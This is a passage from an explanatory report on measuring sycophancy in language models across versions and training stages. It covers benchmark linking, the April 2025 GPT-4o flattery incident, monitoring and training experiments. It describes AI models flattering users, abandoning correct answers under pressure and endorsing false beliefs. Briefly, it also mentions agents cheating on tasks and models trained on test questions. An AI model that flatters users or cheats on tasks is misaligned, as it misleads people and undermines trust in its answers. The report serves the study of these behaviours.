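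Ho and colleagues applied the formula to 179 models and 38 tests. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs, and left out any model with results on three tests or fewer. Only differences between ability and difficulty affect the scores, so the scale has no natural zero. They therefore set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them.

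The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues accept is not strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images, and Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Still, on tests with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average, so capability tests agree well enough for a single scale to be useful.

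### Whether sycophancy has a single scale

Researchers could link sycophancy tests by replacing ability in the formula with resistance and scoring each model by the share of cases in which it does not give in. A model can then have very different scores on different tests without contradicting the formula. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic answers in 0.9% of cases on one set of questions and 72% on another, which could mean that the second set was much harder to resist. But under the formula, a model that resists better than another on one test should also do so on every other test, apart from chance.

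SPINE gives some support for a single scale. Tang and colleagues ran two versions of it, one about factual errors and one about stereotypes, with 100 cases each. The last column below converts the difference between the two results into the formula's units, assuming a slope of 1.

| Model | Failed on false beliefs | Gave in on stereotypes | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 62% | 3.0 |
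| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 55% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 21% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 20% | 2.0 |

The models rank in the same order both times. If there is a single scale, the last column should show the same number for every model. With only 100 cases per result, the four numbers are close enough to be consistent with that. But both versions used the same persistent user and the same grader, Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the models tested.

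Results agree much less when the tests differ more. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni's *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of an earlier test, Syco-bench, which covered separate behaviours such as taking the user's side in a dispute and going along with delusions. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Gemini 3 Flash reversed its stance on only 5.3% of topics, the lowest rate of 17 models. Yet it has the highest rate of ten models, 68%, in *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects test results. Unless the other models in the two comparisons are very different, the two tests cannot be measuring resistance to sycophancy on the same scale.

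Researchers could therefore reasonably link two tests in which users dispute facts, but not link either to a test of flattery. They can keep a separate series for each kind of sycophancy and check that, within each series, the models shared between tests stay in roughly the same order.

Even a series about facts may measure two things at once. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which models change their answers depends on both how far a user's claim moves a model's answer towards it, which is called deference, and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Suppose a user's objection always lowers a model's preference for the correct answer by 2 units. A model that preferred it by 1 unit will switch, while one that preferred it by 3 units will not, even though both are equally deferential.

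*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave in to objections more often when it was less certain. On a set of business questions, it gave in to 20.4% of objections, but the rate was 13.9% where it had shown complete certainty and 29.9% where it had not. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* also found that sycophancy fell strongly as models' general capability rose. A fall in sycophancy from one version to the next may therefore show mainly that newer models know more. Users still benefit, because the newer models keep more correct answers, but these models may give in as older ones did on questions they find difficult.

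### What existing series show

PARROT reports one of the clearest falls in sycophancy from one model version to the next. Çelebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who was confident that a particular wrong option was correct. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model then gave that wrong answer. It was 80% for GPT-4, 16% for GPT-4o, 10% for GPT-4.1 and 4% for GPT-5.

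GPT-4's 80% follow rate includes some answers that were not sycophantic in the strict sense. The model abandoned a correct answer in 54% of cases and switched from a different wrong answer to the user's in another 17%. In about 9%, it had already chosen the user's wrong answer by itself. GPT-5 got 8% of the questions wrong without any pressure. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would match the user's option nearly 3% of the time by coincidence, so its 4% follow rate is close to the lowest the test can show. The improvement since GPT-4 is real and very large, but PARROT can measure almost no further improvement beyond GPT-5.

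In Keough's tests, Gemini's average sycophancy score rose and then fell. The 350 prompts included demands for praise, false assumptions and requests for approval of bad behaviour, and an AI grader scored each response from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without any instruction to avoid sycophancy, the average was 1.90 for the Gemini 2.0 models, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

These averages cover different mixtures of models, because the 2.0 group contained only the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models, while the later groups also contained Pro models. But the rise does not depend on this difference, because the Flash model alone rose from 2.77 to 3.66 on demands for praise, which produced the most sycophancy, before falling to 2.64. Across all models, one plain instruction not to agree with false premises cut the average on these prompts from 3.27 to 1.28, so a change in a system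 prompt could change scores more than a new generation of models.

The grading is the weak point. Keough used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the tested models. A second grader, DeepSeek V3, gave lower scores, but by about half a point for all three generations, so a bias towards one generation is unlikely to explain the pattern. The main grader's sycophancy scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.23 on 73 responses), and the five human raters were Keough, three of Keough's relatives and one other person. Keough also withdrew an earlier figure for agreement among the raters after failing to reproduce it. The rise and fall in AI graders' scores is well supported, but independent human raters might not see changes of the same size.

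Comparing the same versions on different tests shows which trends survive a change of test:

| Versions | Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | PARROT, multiple choice | 80% | 4% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | PARROT, written answers | 63% | 14% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | PARROT, multiple choice | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Cheng and colleagues' advice questions | 91% | 91% |
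| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | PARROT, multiple choice | 21% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | Keough's demands for praise | 2.77 out of 5 | 3.66 out of 5 |

Çelebi and colleagues still found a fall in sycophancy from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though a smaller one, when they kept the same kind of pressure but replaced multiple choice with 100 difficult science questions that models answered in writing. The trends did not hold when the test moved from facts to advice or praise. GPT-5 gave in on facts much less than GPT-4o, but it endorsed users' actions just as often in replies that took a position. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly better than its predecessor at resisting false experts and much worse at resisting people who wanted compliments. None of these series is therefore enough to conclude that sycophancy in general is falling.

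Wizwand lists sycophancy rates of 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 53% for its later model GPT-5.2, but doesn't give the procedure behind them. With 100 cases per model, the gap is unlikely to be chance. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) explains that SYCON-Bench's debates measure how many turns a model lasts before changing its stance and how often it changes, so a single "sycophancy rate" is probably an adaptation of the test. Without the original study, nobody can check who graded the replies or what counted as a failure. The scores are therefore a reason to run the comparison again, but not good evidence of a trend.

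### Developers' figures and the newest models

Developers, unlike outsiders, can measure how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations. Willison quotes Anthropic's report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept its praise proportionate. The report found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

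Such figures describe users' experience better than any set of invented questions, but they are hard to compare over time because people may start asking about different things. Suppose the sycophancy rate is 25% in conversations about relationships and 7% in all others. If relationships grow from a tenth of conversations to a fifth, the overall rate rises from 8.8% to 10.6% even though the model has not changed. A developer that publishes the rate for each topic, as Anthropic did, lets readers distinguish changes in the model from changes in what people ask about.

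OpenAI has also measured sycophancy in actual use. Wizwand's *sycophancy evaluation* lists a change in prevalence of −0.69 among free users, which appears to come from the company's early tests of GPT-5 with real users. If this means a fall of 69%, it is large, but it doesn't show how common sycophancy was before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3% or from 60% to 19%.

Outside tests show that sycophancy persists in the models of late 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues ran FIGS on eight widely used models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found failure rates from 26% to 64%. The test is deliberately hard. The team wrote two versions of each scenario and, where it could, kept one that another model had failed, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

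*CheatBench* (2026) measured deference by asking models for probabilities, such as the chance that regulators will approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. The prompts varied what the user believed or had at stake, and each model answered every prompt 100 times. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts only 1 to 7% of the available distance towards a user who believed in the outcome, but 22 to 34% towards a sceptic. DeepSeek moved about half the distance in both directions. A series of tests that included only users who believed in the outcome would have shown almost no sycophancy in the first three models. Measuring changes in probability also suits long series because it can detect shifts too small to change a yes-or-no answer.

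### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure to catch a change in sycophancy was OpenAI's, even though the company has far more access to its models than any outside researcher. On 25 April 2025, it updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed extravagant flattery. In an example that Willison quotes, the model called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000.

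Willison quotes OpenAI's two explanations of the cause. The company trains the model with several reward signals at once. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also found cases in which memory increased sycophancy, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

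OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because approval is a poor measure of sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic replies, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more sycophantic model slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment. A test that counted unearned praise would have measured sycophancy directly.

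OpenAI started the repair late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt. It replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. OpenAI later said that the old instruction, which many people had blamed, was not the cause and that the new prompt was only a stopgap.

Within days, outside testers could have encountered three different systems under the name GPT-4o: the updated model with the old prompt, the updated model with the new prompt, and the restored model. A weekly test would have had only about an even chance of falling between the release on Friday and the start of the rollback on Monday. A tester who ran it that Monday might have credited the new prompt with an improvement that came from the restored weights, or the reverse.

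OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, as it already did with other safety risks. That makes it worth running a fixed sycophancy test on every candidate model. OpenAI also said it would announce updates to ChatGPT's models even when it expected them to be subtle. Outsiders can then time their tests to these updates, provided that the announcements are complete.

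### When a test stops working

A test saturates when models score so close to its limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. If a model gives in on none of 100 questions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and no successor can do visibly better. In one of Keough's categories, the user asked for approval of something bad they had already done, and every response refused or challenged them. That category can't reveal differences in refusal rates, although the demands for praise still separated the models clearly.

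Longer conversations can keep a test useful as models improve. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on none of SPINE's stereotypes within 5 turns but on 20% within 25. Tang and colleagues recorded a result at every turn, so later researchers can compare models at whichever length still shows a difference. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in on 97% of false beliefs, so a worse model could score only slightly higher.

Researchers have to link a new test to the old one before the old one saturates. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, a one-point error in a score of 60% changes a model's estimated ability by 0.04 units. The same error at 99% changes it by 0.7 units, which is more than the best models improve in a year by their estimate (0.55 units). They suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for a similar reason, since few models have scored well on them yet.

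If researchers replaced easy questions with ones the current model had just failed, its successor would seem to improve even if it were just as sycophantic. Some of those failures were due to chance, so the current model would usually do better too if it answered the same questions again. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions with one model and starting the series with others, or by rerunning the old model on the chosen questions and using the new results for the comparison.

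Training on the test is harder to spot because it can look just like real resistance. PARROT uses questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. A model that has memorised the answers will be less likely to change them when a user objects, even if its developer did nothing about sycophancy. Private questions can expose this, but only if they are new in substance, because a model can still give a memorised answer when the question is reworded.

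### Monitoring from outside

Most of the series described so far were one-off studies that happened to include several versions. In an August 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Metaxa and Engler called for permanent outside monitoring, in which researchers send the same questions to many AI systems every day or week and keep the answers. Their main reason is that nobody can later find out how a chatbot would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time. Their proposal is about political information, but the argument applies equally to sycophancy.

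*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that uses more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics to query models about social issues each week and records when they refuse to answer. In September 2025 the system recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion that disappeared a week later. A yearly study would almost certainly have missed it.

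Chance can also produce short-lived changes like this. If a monitor checks 421 topics each week and flags any change that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it will raise about 21 false alarms a week for each model. Metaxa and Engler rightly describe such results only as possible signs of a change in company policy. A monitor can reduce false alarms by repeating the questions on the same day whenever a result looks unusual, before the model has time to change again. Trends need the same caution, because when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a sudden acceleration still found one 38% of the time on average.

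Sycophancy would cost more to monitor than refusals. One question is usually enough to detect a refusal, whereas a FIGS conversation needs five messages from a simulated user, five replies from the assistant and a grader. Running all 500 scenarios 20 times a week would take 520,000 conversations a year for a single model. A monitor could cut the routine cost by nine tenths by running 50 scenarios each week, and the full set only for new releases and in weeks when those 50 show a change. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and ask legislators to protect researchers from the kind of lawsuits that some social media companies have used to discourage research.

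In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks, a behaviour related to sycophancy. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tracker run from outside the big AI companies lets readers compare competing models, and no company can drop an embarrassing result from it. The wide range of rates shows that the test is far from saturated.

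Unlike a ranking of current models, a sycophancy tracker on the same lines would need to keep the scores of withdrawn models, show the version of the test beside each score, and rerun a few older models whenever the test changes. It should also give separate results for facts, advice and praise. A single overall score could fall for years because assistants had stopped giving in on exam questions, even if they still told people they were right about their families.

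## Findings about training rather than about one model

A tracker that measures how sycophantic each model is after release gives little idea of how the next one will behave, because it records results without their causes. A finding about training could help predict this. If a certain training method reliably makes models give in to users, anyone who learns that a developer has used it on a new model has reason to expect sycophancy before testing it.

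Claims of this kind are about a procedure. They take the form "training a model by this method makes it more sycophantic than it would otherwise have been", and they cover models that nobody has trained yet. This is why they can outlive the models in a study, and also why results from one released model cannot establish them. Researchers need several pieces of evidence, each of which helps to rule out a different explanation:

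| Evidence | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Several training runs with the same method | One run happened to turn out that way. |
| Several lineages | The effect depends on one base model or one developer's data. |
| An intervention, in which researchers change one training step and keep the rest | Something else that changed at the same stage caused the effect. |

### One model or the method behind it

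Researchers met this problem with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Thousands of papers reported on its behaviour, and most relied on the same few published checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such results describe an artefact, meaning one particular set of weights, and may not hold for the training procedure, which includes the architecture, the data and the training method. The weights start at random values and the algorithm goes through the text in a random order, so running the same procedure again would produce a somewhat different model.

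Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times, changing only the random choices made in training. On most language tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. But it beat all of them at recognising questions that mean the same thing, and did worse than all of them on a reading test. The team could not reproduce Google's training exactly, so small differences in method may explain part of these gaps. Still, someone who had tested only the original could easily have mistaken one model's strengths and weaknesses for effects of the training procedure.

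The team also proposed a statistical method that accounts for chance variation in both the training runs and the test questions. It repeatedly draws random samples of each and recalculates the result to show how much it depends on the particular runs and questions. Testing a single run on more questions doesn't make up for the lack of other runs.

When the aim is to test one extra training step, Sellam and colleagues recommend applying it to several runs and comparing each model with itself before the step. Here is an invented example in which a team measures how often five models capitulate:

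| Training run | Before the step | After the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| 2 | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| 3 | 18% | 24% | +6 |
| 4 | 22% | 26% | +4 |
| 5 | 26% | 32% | +6 |

The average rise is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 to 6.2. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the five "before" and five "after" models as separate groups, the interval would run from about −4.5 to 14.5, and the differences between runs would hide the effect.

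Hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a current model 25 times. Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper, and a few projects make this possible by publishing their data and a checkpoint from each stage. Much of what researchers know about the causes of sycophancy comes from two of these projects, OLMo and Tülu 3.

### Do raters teach models to agree?

The best-known claim about how training causes sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and preference optimisation teaches the model to give such answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in human choices published by Anthropic. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters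 were more likely to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

This was evidence of an incentive in the data. How training would respond to it was a separate question, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answered mathematically. For the classic form of preference optimisation, with a reward model and a penalty for large changes, the ideal result is:

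new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model scores one kind of reply a point higher than the other. The share of replies that agree with a user's false claim then changes as follows:

| Agreement before training | If agreeing replies score a point higher | If corrections score a point higher |
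|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% |

The same method can therefore double sycophancy or more than halve it, depending on which replies the reward favours. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. Even if a new developer used an identical reward, the change in percentage points would be small for a model that hardly ever agreed with false claims.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. This depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correction, so strong preferences weigh more than mild ones. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. They prefer agreement in most comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction.

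The researchers tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake or replies that correct it. They collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies of each kind per question, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several replies to each question from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

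That supports the predicted direction, but selecting from finished replies only approximates training. The mathematics also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. If correction earns the higher reward on 60 to 70% of questions, it is far from clear that preference optimisation makes models more sycophantic overall.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Meta, have since questioned how strongly the raters prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they examined three collections of human choices, including the Anthropic data. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection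 with raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

Raters also tended to favour agreement when the user was right, which is not a fault. Cases where the user was wrong are more informative, and the results there differed between datasets. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The answers a developer's raters reward seem to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these choices, so their audit doesn't show how much a weak preference can grow under strong optimisation.

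### Changing one training step

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the preference stage itself in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They first tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (weights). They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave up 12% of its correct answers when challenged, compared with 32% after the preference stage, which used direct preference optimisation, a newer method that needs no reward model. Reinforcement learning afterwards made little difference.

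In about half of the comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model was better, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to capitulate. OLMo 3 capitulated 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on these comparisons alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred. The prompts and answers were identical in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference.

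The team then trained 15 more models with answers from other pairs of teachers. The trained models capitulated more when the teacher that supplied the preferred answers capitulated more than the teacher that supplied the rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

This happened without a rater who liked agreement. Preferred answers agreed with the user in 5.9% of cases and rejected answers in 6.4%. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Users objected to an earlier answer in almost none of the training conversations. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons did not help, so OLMo 3 apparently picked up the tendency from small differences spread across the data. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone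 produced less than half of the increase, which suggests that the contrast between the two teachers mattered most.

Preference optimisation does not always make models sycophantic. It did in OLMo 3, but Tülu 3's official preference stage slightly reduced capitulation. Tülu 3's developers had compared answers from a varied pool of models, and when Blank and colleagues replaced these answers with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. The results for both models fit a narrower claim, that preference optimisation moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including traits that nobody meant to select.

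Instructions to an AI rater can have a similar side effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions that reward desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such qualities, the team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with instructions that emphasised the quality and once with instructions that favoured its opposite.

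After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised the quality and 36.9% when they favoured the opposite. This 3-point gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and it went the same way for all 20 qualities. The effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to produce it. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the gaps went both ways. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it does.

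Sycophancy can also rise without a preference stage in training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took real conversations between people and AI models, had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters on the result. They then asked each original model and its warm version questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

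The warm models made more mistakes than the originals in all four areas. Their error rates rose by 7.4 points on average, from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. About 4 of those points are specific to agreeing with users, and the rest is the general loss of accuracy. When users said they were sad but didn't state a belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

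The controls make this one of the better-supported claims about how training affects sycophancy. Any fine-tuning might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct tone. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Shorter replies explained little of the effect. The study tested warmth training on several model lineages, but it compared only one warm version of each model with its original and did not repeat the training runs.

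Anyone can repeat a training experiment on a newer model, as long as its developer allows fine-tuning or publishes the weights. Researchers can therefore test the claim that warmth training increases errors on each new generation, whereas they can't repeat a measurement of GPT-4o's sycophancy once that model is gone.

### Lead, push and flip

Interventions show what a training step can do. To learn which stage makes models sycophantic in practice, researchers can follow a lineage from its base model to its release. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Jiarui Yao and colleagues (October 2026), follows five lineages of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 13 checkpoints in total. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Because the weights are open, the team could read the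 probability each model gave to every option.

Three quantities describe what the sentence does. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, as a difference between logarithms of probabilities. The push is how much of the lead the suggestion takes away. A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

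push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

For a flip, the push must be at least as large as the original lead. Take a suggestion with a push of 1.5:

| Lead before | Own answer compared with the suggested one | Lead after | Own answer compared with the suggested one | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 times as likely | −0.5 | 0.6 times as likely | Yes |
| 3.0 | 20 times as likely | 1.5 | 4.5 times as likely | No |

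Counting only how often a model switches to the user's suggested answer can make a training stage look beneficial when it isn't. Suppose a base model favours its own answers to four questions over the user's suggestions by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and each suggestion reduces that lead by 1.5. The model switches on two of the four questions. Post-training then triples the leads to 1.5, 3, 6 and 9, and each suggestion now reduces them by 2. The model switches on only one question, so the switch rate has halved even though the user's suggestions have more influence. Larger leads also make the model less likely to correct its wrong answers when the user is right.

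Yao and colleagues found that leads grew in this way. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy improved much less. They therefore compared models on questions where the leads were similar, and found that two forms of sycophancy developed differently.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the question. The base models also ranked sources sensibly, deferring more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The team made ten such comparisons in each lineage and dataset, and 196 of the 200 had the same direction before and after post-training. The size of the effect was less stable. After post-training, three of the lineages gave much more weight to professors and users, while the Llama 3.1 models stayed close to their base.

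Part of this deference may be little more than suggestibility. Simply mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the base models, an opinion from a professor or the user added only about one unit to the effect of a mention alone.

The results for capitulation were different. After the model answered, the researchers objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base did at a similar lead. The released models gave up more than half of the fifth of answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of even the fifth they held most firmly.

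Stages other than preference optimisation also increased capitulation. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference optimisation, consistent with the slight fall that Blank and colleagues measured. In OLMo 2, it rose at every stage. If Yao and colleagues are right, post-training creates capitulation, but no single stage causes it in every recipe.

### How much a model yields, and on which questions

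A larger study from the same month reached a different conclusion about timing. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open lineages, 504 of them from pretraining, using 240 short moral accounts. In one account, the narrator bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and puts peanuts in them instead of chocolate chips.

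Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. They ran each account once with the verdict "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, expressed doubt without offering an alternative, or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The neutral remark served as a control, because some models change their verdicts without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time. They therefore measured capitulation by how much more often a model changed its verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark.

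In most lineages, models already yielded to users before post-training. The base version of OLMo 3 7B abandoned its verdict 54 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. Late in pretraining, its developers had added data that included instructions and answers, and within 2,000 training steps this gap rose from 24 to 59 points. K2-Horizon, another open model, yielded from the first checkpoint available. Apertus, an open Swiss model, resembled the models that Yao and colleagues describe, as its gap grew from 10 points in the base model to 27 after supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 lineages, the gap typically changed by 11 points between base model and release, rising in some and falling in others.

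An average rate doesn't show which questions a model yields on. If one model yields on the first five of ten questions and another on the last five, both have a rate of 50% even though they share no weaknesses. Huang and Cai measured this pattern separately by recording how strongly each checkpoint yielded on each account, then asked how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicts the released model's.

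A model may change its answers to some questions whatever the user says, so the researchers first predicted the released model's pattern from how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure and measured, on held-out accounts, how much of the remaining error this removed. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error. A sibling, which someone else had post-trained from the same base model, removed only 19%.

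The base models were even less useful for prediction, typically removing 3% of the remaining error across the 29 lineages. Post-training had mostly replaced their weak points with different ones. For example, Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base, yet they reacted very differently to the peanut story. When the user opposed the verdict, the chance that the model would abandon it rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

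Five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning were exceptions. In these, the base removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation change the pattern most, although Huang and Cai did not vary these stages one at a time.

The evidence also has the gap that Sellam and colleagues identified, because each lineage is a single training run. Huang and Cai's margins of error cover only the choice of accounts. Sibling models differ by chance as well as in their data and methods. If the Tülu team repeated its post-training with the same data in a different random order, the new model might or might not have the same weak points. Until someone tries this, nobody can say how much of the pattern comes from the training recipe and how much is particular to the individual model.

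### Why the two studies disagree

Yao and colleagues conclude that capitulation mostly arises in post-training, while Huang and Cai find it in most base models. Their tests differed in several ways:

| | Yao and colleagues | Huang and Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Factual questions with one correct answer | Moral judgements, with factual claims as a check |
| First answer | The model's own, and correct | Written by the researchers, whether right or wrong |
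| Main test of capitulation | An objection that names no alternative | An opinion that names the opposite verdict |
| Allowance for unstable answers | Comparison at similar leads | Subtraction of changes after a neutral remark |
| Lineages | 5 | 30 |

The source of the first answer probably matters a good deal. A model that chose the correct answer itself usually has some basis for it in its weights. Researchers may insert a verdict the model would never have given, and abandoning that verdict can be an improvement, as when it calls the peanut cookies acceptable. A base model could therefore yield often in Huang and Cai's test and still keep its own correct answers in Yao and colleagues' test.

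The kind of pressure matters too. When the user named another answer in Yao and colleagues' tests, the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half of the questions, however large its first answer's lead had been. That result is much closer to what Huang and Cai report. Huang and Cai's neutral remark can't explain why they found more capitulation in base models, since subtracting the changes that follow the remark usually lowers their figures.

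The two teams also tested different models. The base models that Yao and colleagues could test in conversation were Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, all from 2024. The newer OLMo 3 ended its pretraining with data that resemble an assistant's work. Other developers have also moved such data into pretraining, so a model may now learn to act as an assistant before post-training begins. These data are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Apertus also saw some instruction data during pretraining and hardly yielded until fine-tuning.

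Both results can be true if each is stated narrowly. A few base models from 2024 rarely gave up correct factual answers when a user merely expressed doubt, and their post-trained versions did so much more often. Most base models in a larger, newer set already gave up an inserted verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion. Neither result supports a general claim about whether sycophancy begins in pretraining or post-training.

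### What carries over to a new model

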